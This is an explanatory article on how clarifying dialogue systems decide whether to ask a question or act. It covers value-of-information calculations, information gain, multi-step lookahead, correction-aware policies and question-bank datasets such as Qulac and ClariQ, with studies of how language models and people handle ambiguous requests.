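# Deciding when to ask and generating what to ask in clarifying dialogue systems

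## What does a system decide when it asks a clarifying question?

A clarifying question is one that a system asks its user to settle what an unclear request means or requires. Voice assistants, conversational search engines and chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it) all need such questions because people leave things out of their requests, and the system then has to fill in what is missing or ask about it.

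A user might type "Book a flight to London" into a travel assistant. The user probably means the capital of England, but London in Ontario, Canada, also has an airport. The request doesn't include a date, a departure airport or a price limit. The assistant may be able to get the date from a calendar entry and infer the departure airport from the user's home address. Even then, it would be unclear which London the user means and whether they would change planes to save money.

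### Three operations

The assistant can now make a booking or ask a question. This choice between asking and committing to an answer or action is the ask-or-act decision, which is what people mean by "when to ask". The assistant makes it again at every turn, since it can follow the user's reply with a booking or another question.

Suppose the assistant's designers stored three questions: "Do you mean London, England, or London, Ontario?", "Would you accept one stop for a lower fare?" and "Would you like a window seat?" The questions available to a system at a given turn form its candidate set, and choosing one of them is question selection. Producing them is question generation, whether a designer wrote them months earlier or a language model composes them during the conversation. Deciding what to ask involves both, and a system can do one well and the other badly. For example, an assistant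 that selects well still cannot ask which London the user means if that question is missing from its candidate set.

Researchers call the rule that decides whether to ask or act, and which question to ask, a selection policy. One rule usually does both because the decision to ask depends on the best question available. For example, the assistant has a good reason to ask if it can ask which London the user means, but not if it can only ask about a window seat, because the answer wouldn't help it identify the destination. Decision theory measures a question's usefulness by its value of information, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from hearing the answer. To estimate this value, a system needs a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible meanings of the request (say, 97% England and 3% Ontario). It also needs an answer model, which predicts how a user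 with a given intent would answer a given question.

Question generation is usually separate from the selection policy, which makes failures hard to diagnose. If an assistant books a trip to the wrong London without asking which one the user meant, its policy may undervalue questions, or the policy may be sound but have no useful question to choose from. The conversation log is the same in both cases. This is one reason many experiments use a question bank, a set of candidate questions that the researchers write beforehand and give to every method they test.

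### Needless questions and wrong guesses

A system deciding whether to ask or act can make two kinds of mistake. It can ask a question whose answer it does not need, or it can act on a meaning the user did not intend.

A needless question takes the user's time and attention and delays the task. It can also do harm later. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that users who must confirm many trivial actions may start confirming everything automatically. Such a user would probably also accept the one confirmation request that mentions Ontario.

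The harm from a wrong guess varies much more. The user loses a few seconds if a chatbot gives the birthplace of the wrong actor, but loses the fare if the travel assistant buys a non-refundable ticket to the wrong country. OpenAI's examples of harmful guesses are a financial transaction and a text message for a spouse that goes to an ex. A badly chosen question can interrupt the user without preventing the wrong guess, as when the assistant asks about window seats and then buys a ticket to the wrong country.

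*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022), an early statement of the problem for large language models, combined needless questions and wrong answers in a single score. A correct answer earned one point, or 0.8 if the system had first asked for clarification of a question that was already clear. A wrong answer earned nothing. Kuhn and colleagues called the 0.8 arbitrary and reported that their results held across a range of penalties. Fixed penalties are reasonable for trivia, where one mistake is about as bad as another, but they would suit the travel assistant poorly because a wrong seat would count the same as a wrong continent.

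### How OpenAI tells its models to weigh the two

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version in 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. By October 2025 that line had grown into a section with worked examples. The most recent revision, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. It also adjusted some default behaviours and added advice on using past conversations and memories to work out what a user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text and its predecessor "philosophically and practically similar". The details below come from the October 2025 version.

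In that version OpenAI told its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. A model should first try to fill the gap from the context or from trusted sources such as files and the web, and should turn to the user only if the uncertainty remains. Even then, instead of asking, it can state its assumption so that the user can correct it, make an informed guess, take a cautious first step, or say what further information would improve the answer, and it can combine these. By default, the model should attempt the task and mention what would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too ambiguous or difficult.

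In OpenAI's worked examples, when a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. OpenAI marked asking only "New York or Minnesota?" as a violation. When a user asks for the roster of "the giants", however, the model should ask which of three teams the user means, or answer for all of them. It may pick the San Francisco baseball team only if it has a reason to, such as a stored memory that the user is a fan.

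These two requests are similar in that several places or teams share each name, and OpenAI did not explain why it treated them differently. A plausible reason is that a question about colleges is much more likely to be about one Rochester than the other, while the probability for the Giants is spread over several teams.

In a third example, the request has only one meaning, but the model still needs more information. A user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for a husband, and OpenAI preferred that the model ask about the tone and shared memories, because a generic card "would not really advance the conversation". Only the user knows these details, so the model couldn't find them by searching. Context can also rule out a question. When a developer asks for Python code to be rewritten in JavaScript and wants only valid code back, the preferred reply assumes a particular runtime environment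 and notes the assumption in a code comment.

OpenAI asked for more caution from models that take actions in the world. In its example, a user planning a trip to London gives the dates, the departure airport and the part of the city, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved account. The preferred reply sets out a six-point plan and asks whether it is right before booking anything. The assistant assumed three of the plan's details: non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and completion within 24 hours. The user can correct all three when answering this one question. An assistant with a stock of single-issue questions would need several turns to check the same details, or would leave some unchecked, so the gain here comes from how the assistant composed its question.

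### What language models do when nobody trains them to ask

OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models did not yet fully behave as the document describes. Experiments on older models from several companies suggest that, by default, they err almost entirely on the side of guessing rather than asking.

Kuhn and colleagues observed this in 2022 with two versions of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They built 200 pairs of trivia questions, each with a clear version and an ambiguous one. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" When instructed to ask for clarification if a question was ambiguous, GPT-3 still rarely asked, and its accuracy rose only slightly. Forcing it to ask every time raised its accuracy on the ambiguous questions but also produced needless questions about the clear ones.

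Their own method first gives the model a few labelled examples and has it judge whether a new question is ambiguous. If the question is not ambiguous, the model answers it. If it is, a second prompt has the model write a clarifying question. A user simulator, meaning a program or language model that answers in place of a person, then replies. Here the simulator was a language model that was given the clear version of the question. The first model then answers the original question using the reply.

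CLAM thus decides whether to ask before it generates a question, and it generates only one, so it has no alternatives to choose from. It also cannot withhold a question that turns out to be poor. The judging step worked well enough for Kuhn and colleagues to conclude that language models can detect ambiguous questions but do not normally respond by asking for clarification.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured the same gap on ten later models (six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family). They drew 425 unambiguous and 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that human annotators have sorted by ambiguity. "Who played Annie?", for instance, is ambiguous because each film version has a different answer. In one test, the models labeled each question as ambiguous or not. In another, they were just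 asked the question, and a separate model, GPT-5-nano, classified each response as an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or some combination.

The table gives results for six of the ten models when tested without background passages. The share of clear questions that each model called ambiguous is derived from its reported accuracy on them.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
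|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-4, labelled at least 54.8% of the ambiguous questions correctly. Yet no model asked a clarifying question about more than 4.9% of them, or about 28 of 575. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. When Su and Cardie supplied passages from Wikipedia, most models asked even less often, and several became more likely to call a question unambiguous. GPT-4o's accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell by 17.9 percentage points. Su and Cardie suspect that the models took the presence of supporting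 text as a sign that the question had an answer.

The models' behaviour may be somewhat better than the results suggest, for two reasons. The prompt told the models to answer, which discourages questions. Also, a response that stated its assumption and then answered, as OpenAI recommends in the Rochester case, counted as a plain answer unless it also asked a question. The figures therefore show that the models rarely asked questions, but not how often they guessed without stating their assumption.

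The rates above may also not hold for the successors to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. For one newer model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* still suggested that developers add an instruction to respond to ambiguous requests by asking up to three precise questions or presenting two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions.

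The cause of this behavior is uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues conjectured that the models' training data contained few dialogues with clarifying questions. Su and Cardie suggested that the behavior comes from a later stage of training, in which models learn to produce the responses human raters prefer, because raters favor direct answers over admissions of doubt. Neither group tested its explanation.

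The word "knowing" in Su and Cardie's title also overstates how well the models detect ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B labeled 69.7% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones, so its label carried almost no information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest gap of the ten models, at about 24 percentage points. If GPT-4.1 asked for clarification whenever it labeled a question ambiguous, it would ask about roughly 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions in this sample and 220 of the 425 clear ones, so about a third of its requests would be unnecessary. Whether that is better than guessing depends on how bad an interruption is compared with a mistake, which the label "ambiguous" doesn't measure.

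## How does a system choose between asking and acting when the questions are given?

To judge whether a question is worth asking, a system has to measure the interruption and the mistake the question might prevent on the same scale. Decision theory uses utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the user. For example, a right action might have a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, while each question subtracts 0.1.

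In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out the comparison for business problems, such as how large a sample to take before choosing between two actions. Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), applied it to how much a construction company should pay to learn the lowest competing bid for a contract. Dong, Hu and colleagues, in *Value of Information* (2026), applied the same rule to language models that must either clarify a request or commit to an action. The notation below mostly follows theirs.

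### From belief to decision

The calculation starts from the belief b, which gives each possible intent θ a probability b(θ). U(θ, a) is the utility of taking action a when the user's intent is θ. The expected utility of an action is the average of these utilities, weighted by the belief. A system that had to act now would take the action with the highest expected utility, so the value of acting now is:

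V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Now suppose the system asks question q and hears answer y. It revises its belief to b_y by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the intents that made this answer likely and lowers the others. The best action under the revised belief is worth V(b_y). The system can't know in advance which answer it will hear, but averaging its answer model's predictions over the belief gives p(y | q, b), the overall probability of the answer. The value of information is the expected value after the answer minus the value of acting now:

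VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

For each candidate question, the system computes how much it expects the answer to improve its choice of action, then subtracts a penalty for asking. If the highest-scoring question scores above zero, the system asks it, revises its belief and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose a user wants a hotel in Rochester, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to Rochester, New York, and 0.4 to Rochester, Minnesota. A hotel in the right city is worth 1 and one in the wrong city is worth 0. If the assistant acts now, it should choose New York, which has an expected value of 0.6. If it asks "New York or Minnesota?", the answer will reveal the user's intent completely, and the assistant can choose correctly for a value of 1. The value of information (VoI) is therefore 0.4. Subtracting a penalty of 0.1 for asking leaves 0.3, so the assistant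 should ask.

If a right choice is worth only 0.2, perhaps because the user is just browsing, acting now is worth 0.12 and acting after the answer is worth 0.2. The VoI falls to 0.08, less than the cost of the question, so the assistant should act, even though it is as uncertain about the city as in the previous case.

If a question would fully reveal what the user wants, its value of information (VoI) is the probability of a wrong guess times the loss from it. A travel assistant that is 97% sure its user means London, England, should ask only if the loss from booking the wrong London is more than about 33 times the burden of asking, as it probably is when the fare is non-refundable.

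The value of information (VoI) cannot be negative, since a system can always ignore an answer and act as it would have without asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, assuming that the system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and that a question changes only what the system knows, not which actions it can take. A language model that guesses at its revised belief may not follow Bayes' rule, and its VoI estimates can then be negative.

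VoI is zero when the system would take the same action after every answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points to an exception that matters for assistants by counting a change in authorization as a possible source of value, alongside changes in the belief and in the value of later actions. "Shall I go ahead and pay?" can be worth asking even if the assistant is sure of the answer, because it isn't allowed to pay without permission.

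The cost of a question is hard to measure. Raiffa and Schlaifer's subtraction requires measuring the benefit of a good action and the cost of information in the same unit. That unit could be money, but they also suggested patients cured or hours of research. For a clarifying question, it has to account for the user's time and irritation. Dong and colleagues assigned each question a fixed cost and described measuring people's mental effort as an open research problem.

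### Fixed numbers, thresholds and information gain

Many systems use simpler rules. Under a fixed-round rule, the system asks a set number of questions, k, and then acts, regardless of how clear the request is. Kuhn and colleagues used this type of rule with k = 1 when they tested GPT-3 with forced clarification.

A confidence threshold is more flexible. The system keeps asking until its confidence in the best action reaches a chosen level. In the Rochester example, this can give the same decisions as VoI. If the system's confidence is p and a right action is worth u, a fully revealing question is worth (1 − p)u, so asking is worthwhile whenever p is below 1 − c/u, where c is the cost of the question. With a cost of 0.1, the right threshold is 50% when a right action is worth 0.2, 90% when it is worth 1, and 99% when it is worth 10. A designer who knows the stakes can set one threshold that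 works well, but an assistant that both recommends films and buys plane tickets needs several. Dong and colleagues found that the best threshold also changed with the cost of a question.

The third alternative is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG), the expected reduction in uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), in bits. It is zero when the system is certain and highest when all intents are equally likely.

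EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y | q, b) H(b_y)

A belief split 0.6 to 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so a fully revealing question has an EIG of 0.97 bits. Suppose the assistant knows which Rochester the user means and is unsure only whether the trip is for business (0.6) or a family visit (0.4), and the same hotel is best for both. "Is this trip for business?" still has an EIG of 0.97 bits. But acting is worth 1.0 with or without the answer, so the question's VoI is zero and asking it would lose 0.1.

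Even when the possibilities call for different actions, a question can be of no use to the decision. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013, first presented in 1991) analysed a choice between treating a patient and not treating. If treating a healthy patient does harm C and treating a sick one brings benefit B, treatment is better when the probability of disease exceeds C/(C + B). With C = 1 and B = 4, that threshold is 20%. A test that would move the probability from 50% to either 70% or 30% provides information, but the doctor should treat the patient after either result, so the test has no value for this decision.

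How much a detail matters depends on the user's purpose. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table is probably more important, but no measure of uncertainty about the picture alone would show that.

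EIG also doesn't determine when to stop asking. It is measured in bits and the burden of a question is not, so systems that use it usually add a question budget or a confidence threshold. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that EIG and VoI agree exactly on one task, in which the system only reports probabilities and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true intent. In that task, reducing uncertainty is the same as increasing expected reward.

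### Questions that only prepare for other questions

The VoI formula above assumes that the system will act as soon as it hears the answer, which is called one-step or myopic lookahead. Heckerman and colleagues noted that this assumption contradicts the way systems use the formula, since they consider another question after each answer. As a result, a system may stop because no single question is worth asking, although two together would be.

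Considering only one question ahead can fail badly, as a guessing game shows. Suppose the user is thinking of one of 100 equally likely animals, a correct guess scores 1 and each yes/no question carries a penalty of 0.01. Guessing immediately has an expected score of 0.01. Asking a question that rules something out whichever way the user answers raises this to 0.02 before the penalty, whether the question splits the animals 50–50 or singles out one of them. The VoI of 0.01 only equals the penalty, so the system guesses at once and is almost always wrong. Seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.07. EIG is a much better guide here because it favors the even split, which provides 1 bit, over a question about a single animal, which provides 0.08 bits.

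Dong and colleagues' animal game has the same number of animals and the same reward, with a penalty of at least 0.01 per question. A system using an exact one-step calculation from equal probabilities would therefore never ask a question. Their system used a language model's probability estimates, which may not match the exact calculation.

One-step lookahead can also pick the wrong question. For example, a support assistant is helping a customer who has lost their internet connection. The customer needs either a reset or a visit from an engineer, with equal probability, and is equally likely to have an old or a new router. On old routers, the left light shows which remedy is needed and the right light is on or off at random. On new routers, the right light shows the remedy and the left light is random. Choosing the correct remedy scores 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

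Asking for the model leaves the two remedies equally likely, so its one-step VoI is zero. Asking about the left light raises the chance of choosing correctly from 0.5 to 0.75, because that light is the relevant one half the time. The assistant therefore asks about the left light, then acts because neither remaining question has any one-step VoI. Its net result is 0.65, after subtracting 0.1 for the question. Asking for the model and then about the relevant light would have identified the correct remedy with certainty, for a net result of 0.8 after subtracting 0.2 for the two questions.

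Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, studied this structure, in which the answer to a context question gives no information about the final answer but helps the system choose what to ask next. Looking further ahead can help, but two steps may not be enough. When the final answer depends on whether an odd or even number of three noisy yes/no facts are true, Sengupta proved that two-step lookahead finds no value in asking, while three-step lookahead does. The number of combinations to check grows roughly as (number of questions × answers per question)^k for k steps. With twenty yes/no questions, that is about 40 combinations for one step, 1,600 for two and 64,000 for three.

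A method that takes less computation is to calculate EIG about the right variables. In the router example, the model question has an EIG of zero about the remedy. If the system instead tracks the model and the remedy together, the model question has an EIG of 1 bit and each light question has 0.5 bits, so the system correctly asks for the model first. If it tracks the model and both lights, all three questions have an EIG of 1 bit, so EIG cannot rank them.

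Sengupta found the same sensitivity in larger simulations, where a correct prediction scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1. Looking three steps ahead instead of two raised the average score by 0.037. A method that used EIG about a well-chosen set of facts and calculated when to stop came within about 0.003 of the three-step search, with a twelfth of the computation. When Sengupta made the description also record the answer to an irrelevant question, this method lost 0.036, nearly as much as the third step of lookahead had gained.

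The loss from looking only one step ahead is often modest. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this in a simulated animal-guessing game played by GPT-5. At each position, the researchers simulated eight continuations of each of four candidate questions. Choosing the first question by its EIG over two questions left 25.8 possible animals after two questions, compared with 28.0 for one-step EIG. Looking three questions ahead left 18.0 after three, compared with 20.3 for one-step EIG. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025), which covers the related problem of choosing which measurement to take next, describes one-step information gain as one of the most common rules and often an effective one. One-step rules are therefore a reasonable default when one question can settle the request, but a poor one when there are many possible intents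 or the system first needs to learn which follow-up to ask.

### Do people ask in this way?

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's clarifying questions follow a similar calculation. They used expected regret, the amount someone expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. Expected regret equals the VoI of a question that reveals everything (0.4 in the Rochester example), so no real question can be worth more.

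In their first experiment, 125 people played someone answering a question. In one scenario, a customer walks into a bar and asks what drinks it has. The bartender can list all the drinks, list only the cocktails, list only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer is after. The researchers varied the length of the list (four or eight drinks) and whether customers were equally likely to want either category or almost certain to want one of them. Each participant saw all four combinations, in different scenarios.

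Uncertainty about the customer's preference multiplied the odds of a clarifying question by nearly five when the list was long (log-odds difference 1.58, 95% interval 0.75 to 2.48). When the list was short, participants listed everything instead of asking, and uncertainty had no clear effect on whether they asked (log-odds difference −0.21, 95% interval −0.99 to 0.58).

Expected regret explains the difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted a model in which a correct short answer is worth 1 and a full list is worth somewhat less because it takes more effort. With their average estimates, expected regret is 0.32 when the list is long and the customer's preference is uncertain, 0.17 when the list is long and the preference is fairly certain, and 0.11 when the list is short in either case. Uncertainty matters little with a short list because reciting four drinks covers every possibility.

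The fitted model shifts from acting to asking more gradually than the VoI rule, which switches sharply. At the same estimates, its probability of asking is roughly 44% at the lowest regret and 62% at the highest. The model predicted behaviour better than versions that left out either effort or uncertainty, and its predicted rates of asking fitted the data well. It did not capture a tendency to choose whichever category the scenario mentioned last.

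The second experiment, with 120 participants, gives weaker support. People read requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each of several actions. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The rating for asking a clarifying question rose by 19.9 points from one cabinet to two, but by only 0.03 points from two to three, although a random guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three. The rating was only 4.5 points higher when the possible mistakes were more serious.

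Tsvilodub and colleagues read the jump as a sign that people first use something like a threshold to decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare the possible actions. That is plausible, but they did not fit their model to this experiment, and they did not vary how burdensome it was to ask in either experiment. The results are stronger evidence that people weigh uncertainty and stakes together than they are for any exact formula.

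### When the user can correct the action

Users can often correct a system after it acts. Someone who gets hotels in the wrong Rochester, for example, can say "No, Minnesota." The discussion so far has left this out by assuming that the conversation ends when the system acts. REVOIR, a system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, includes it. REVOIR compares the value of asking before acting with the value of acting immediately and then acting again if the user corrects it.

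In the Rochester example, suppose a correction reduces the value of the result by 0.1, as a question does, and a wrong first attempt does no other harm. Asking then has a value of 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. Acting is right 60% of the time and needs a correction 40% of the time, so its value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Acting is now better because only users who get the wrong result have to make a correction, whereas every user would have to answer the question. Asking would be better if a correction reduced the value by more than 0.25, as it would with a non-refundable booking.

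Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions with several documented interpretations. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. REVOIR maintained a belief over five possible intents, used a language model to write five candidate questions, and chose among them by estimated VoI. Messages carried no penalty up to a word budget and an increasing penalty beyond it. The comparison methods included a version that maximised EIG with the same penalties, an entropy threshold, and ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step.

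The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. The budgets are words per message for the assistant and the user.

| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Score | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, 100/50 words | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 200/100 words | 3.95 | 0.544 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.562 |
| REVOIR, 400/200 words | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
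| EIG, 100/50 words | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| EIG, 200/100 words | 5.32 | 0.540 | 5.66 | 1.25 | 0.577 |
| EIG, 400/200 words | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions once users could correct it. With the two larger budgets in the table, the total of questions and corrections also fell, from 5.57 to 3.85 in the largest case. With the smallest budget, it rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24. The EIG version hardly changed how much it asked, because the prospect of a correction doesn't change its measure of uncertainty.

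The methods differ much less in answer quality. Llama scored 0.495 when answering directly, and a version that had seen the correct answer scored only 0.619, so all these methods fall within a narrow range. ReAct did about as well as REVOIR. EIG had the best score in the table when corrections were possible, but it used nearly seven questions and corrections per conversation. REVOIR's main advantage with this model is that it gets similar answers while asking less of the user.

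With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the EIG and entropy methods came close to REVOIR's scores but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when corrections were impossible. ReAct asked very few questions, and almost none at higher reasoning settings. Longer reasoning did not make this model better at detecting when it should ask.

REVOIR also did well on ADAPT, a simulation in which an assistant cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Corrections were not possible there. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a system that always asked by around six percentage points, but only when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as always asking, with an eleventh of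 the questions.

The case for acting first depends on users noticing mistakes. In the CondAmbigQA test, the simulator compared each answer with a stored description of the intended meaning. A real user who asks about colleges in Rochester may not realise that the figures are for the wrong city. Nine people who reviewed logged conversations agreed with the simulator's verdict in 72 of 89 cases, but they too were shown the intended meaning.

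### The best question available

With or without corrections, the system compares acting with the best question it has. If Q is the candidate set, the basic rule is to ask when:

max over q in Q of [VoI(q) − c] > 0

Raiffa and Schlaifer took the list of possible experiments as given. They regarded choosing which options to consider as a matter of intuition that comes before any calculation.

A confidence threshold does not depend on how useful the available questions are. With a 90% threshold, the Rochester assistant, which is 60% confident in New York, would ask even if its only question were whether the user wants breakfast. Under the VoI rule, adding a question never lowers the maximum value, but removing the best question can make the system act instead of ask, even if its belief, the stakes and the penalty for asking stay the same.

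## Why do researchers fix the set of questions?

The VoI rule compares acting with asking the best available question, so a system's behaviour depends on its questions as well as its rule. In *A Survey of Conversational Search*, Mo, Mao and colleagues (2024) name the two main challenges of clarification as recognising when it is necessary and generating a suitable question. If an experiment varies the rule and the questions at the same time, researchers cannot tell which of them affected the results.

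### Separating the policy from the questions

Suppose researchers compare two policies for the Rochester assistant, which has 60% confidence that its user means New York. One policy asks only if a question's VoI exceeds the penalty of 0.1. The other asks one question whenever the assistant's confidence is below 90%. Each policy has its own question generator, which produces "Do you want breakfast?" for the VoI policy and "New York or Minnesota?" for the threshold policy. The VoI policy acts without asking and scores 0.6 on average, while the threshold policy asks and scores 0.9.

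The threshold policy wins only because it had the better question. If both policies had the city question, both would ask it and score 0.9. If both had only the breakfast question, the VoI policy would still score 0.6, while the threshold policy would waste a question and score 0.5. When both policies share a question bank, any difference in their scores must come from something other than the available questions, such as the policies themselves.

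Designers of spoken dialogue systems worked with fixed questions long before language models could write new ones. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011, first published in 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone service that helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. NJFun had to collect an activity, a place and a time of day through an imperfect speech recogniser. It could begin with an open prompt ("How may I help you?") or ask for one item at a time. After each item, it could ask the caller to confirm ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or carry on, which is a small decision about whether to ask or act.

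Singh and colleagues wrote all these prompts and templates in advance and had the system learn only when to use them. They described the state of a conversation with a few features, such as the recogniser's confidence, which gave 62 possible states. In 42 of these, the system could choose between two actions, so there were 2^42 possible policies, or more than four trillion.

NJFun first made its choices at random in 311 conversations with 54 AT&T employees. The researchers used these conversations to estimate what tended to follow each choice, then calculated the policy most likely to complete the task. This policy started with the open prompt, became more directive if that failed, and mostly checked items that the recogniser was unsure of. In 124 conversations with 21 new callers, the share of conversations in which NJFun searched for exactly the right activity, place and time rose from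 52% to 64%. This rise fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the improvement on a measure that gave partial credit was significant (p = 0.029). Callers' own ratings did not improve.

Fixed prompts also let the researchers make sure that every possible sequence would make sense to a caller, so NJFun could choose prompts at random. The researchers could then estimate how other policies would have performed without running them, by picking out the training conversations in which the random choices happened to match each policy. Five standard hand-designed policies averaged between −0.6 and 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, with only 5 to 15 matching conversations each. The learned policy averaged 0.67 in 12 conversations, but this was probably too high because the same conversations had helped to select the policy. With the new callers, the policy averaged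 only 0.27. These estimates are rough, but a policy that wrote its own prompts would have had almost no matching conversations to learn from.

### Recording the answers in advance

To test a policy, researchers need someone to answer its questions. They can collect answers once and reuse them for any number of policies, but only if they know the questions beforehand. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) gave this reason for using a question bank in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*. They described a search system that generates several clarifying questions and then selects one. Testing it without live users would require a human answer to every question it might generate, so they replaced the generator with a bank and assumed that the bank contained every possible question, which they acknowledged was not entirely realistic.

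The Qulac dataset starts from 198 search topics that TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, had already divided into 762 facets. A facet is one thing that a person typing a query might want. One facet of "dog heat", for example, is the effect of excessive heat on dogs.

For each topic, two crowd workers looked through search results and autocomplete suggestions to find facets, and each wrote six questions. Two experts then removed duplicates and invalid questions, and added questions for facets that needed more specific ones. This left 2,639 questions, or about 13 per topic. Other workers answered one question at a time as if they wanted one particular facet. They covered the combinations of facet and question within each topic, which produced 10,277 question-answer pairs.

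With these pairs, researchers can test a selection policy by looking up the answers. The policy picks a question, the dataset supplies the answer for the user's facet, and the search engine runs again with the question and answer added to the query. TREC's assessors had already judged which documents were relevant to each facet, so researchers can measure whether the results improved.

With a fixed set, researchers can also calculate the best possible choice of question. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues did this with an oracle, a system with information that no real system would have. It tried every question with its recorded answer and kept the one that gave the best ranking. Their abstract reports that one ideal question raised P@1, the share of searches whose top result is relevant, by over 170%. In the detailed results, P@1 rose by 158%, from 19.3% to 49.9%, and a related measure, nDCG@1,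 rose by 173%.

A real policy has to choose a question before the user answers. Across the full set of test conversations, including some with several questions, the original query had a P@1 of 18.4%. The researchers' own selection policy, NeuQS, raised this to 26.6%, while the oracle reached 38.2%, so NeuQS achieved about two-fifths of the oracle's gain. Always choosing the worst question gave a P@1 of 14.5%, which was worse than asking nothing.

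Qulac gives every system the same set of questions to choose from, but scores still depend on how well the search engine uses the answers. One simulated user wanted to know how to do the "sit and reach test". NeuQS asked, "Do you want to know how to perform this test?" and received "Yes, I do." The question matched the user's need exactly, but the search results became much worse. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues suggest that the search engine, which relied on matching words, could not use an exchange that shared no words with the relevant documents.

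Qulac also leaves out the ask-or-act decision. All its topics have several facets, and the number of questions in each conversation is fixed. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) added that decision in a competition called ClariQ, which included some clear requests and had two separate tasks. In one, a system rated how much a request needed clarification, from 1 to 4. In the other, it chose a question from the bank for a request that needed one, and its score depended on how much the question and its recorded answer improved the search results.

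*Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of 3,304 questions on 298 topics, 48 of which have a single meaning. Annotators rated how much each request needed clarification, giving "What is average charitable donation?" a 1 and "I'm looking for information on worm" a 4. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

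Separate scores show whether a system is bad at recognising unclear requests or at choosing questions. However, the rating describes only the request, so the request about worms would still deserve a 4 if the question bank held no useful question for it. The rating task is therefore closer to the ambiguity labelling that Su and Cardie tested than to a full decision about whether to ask or act.

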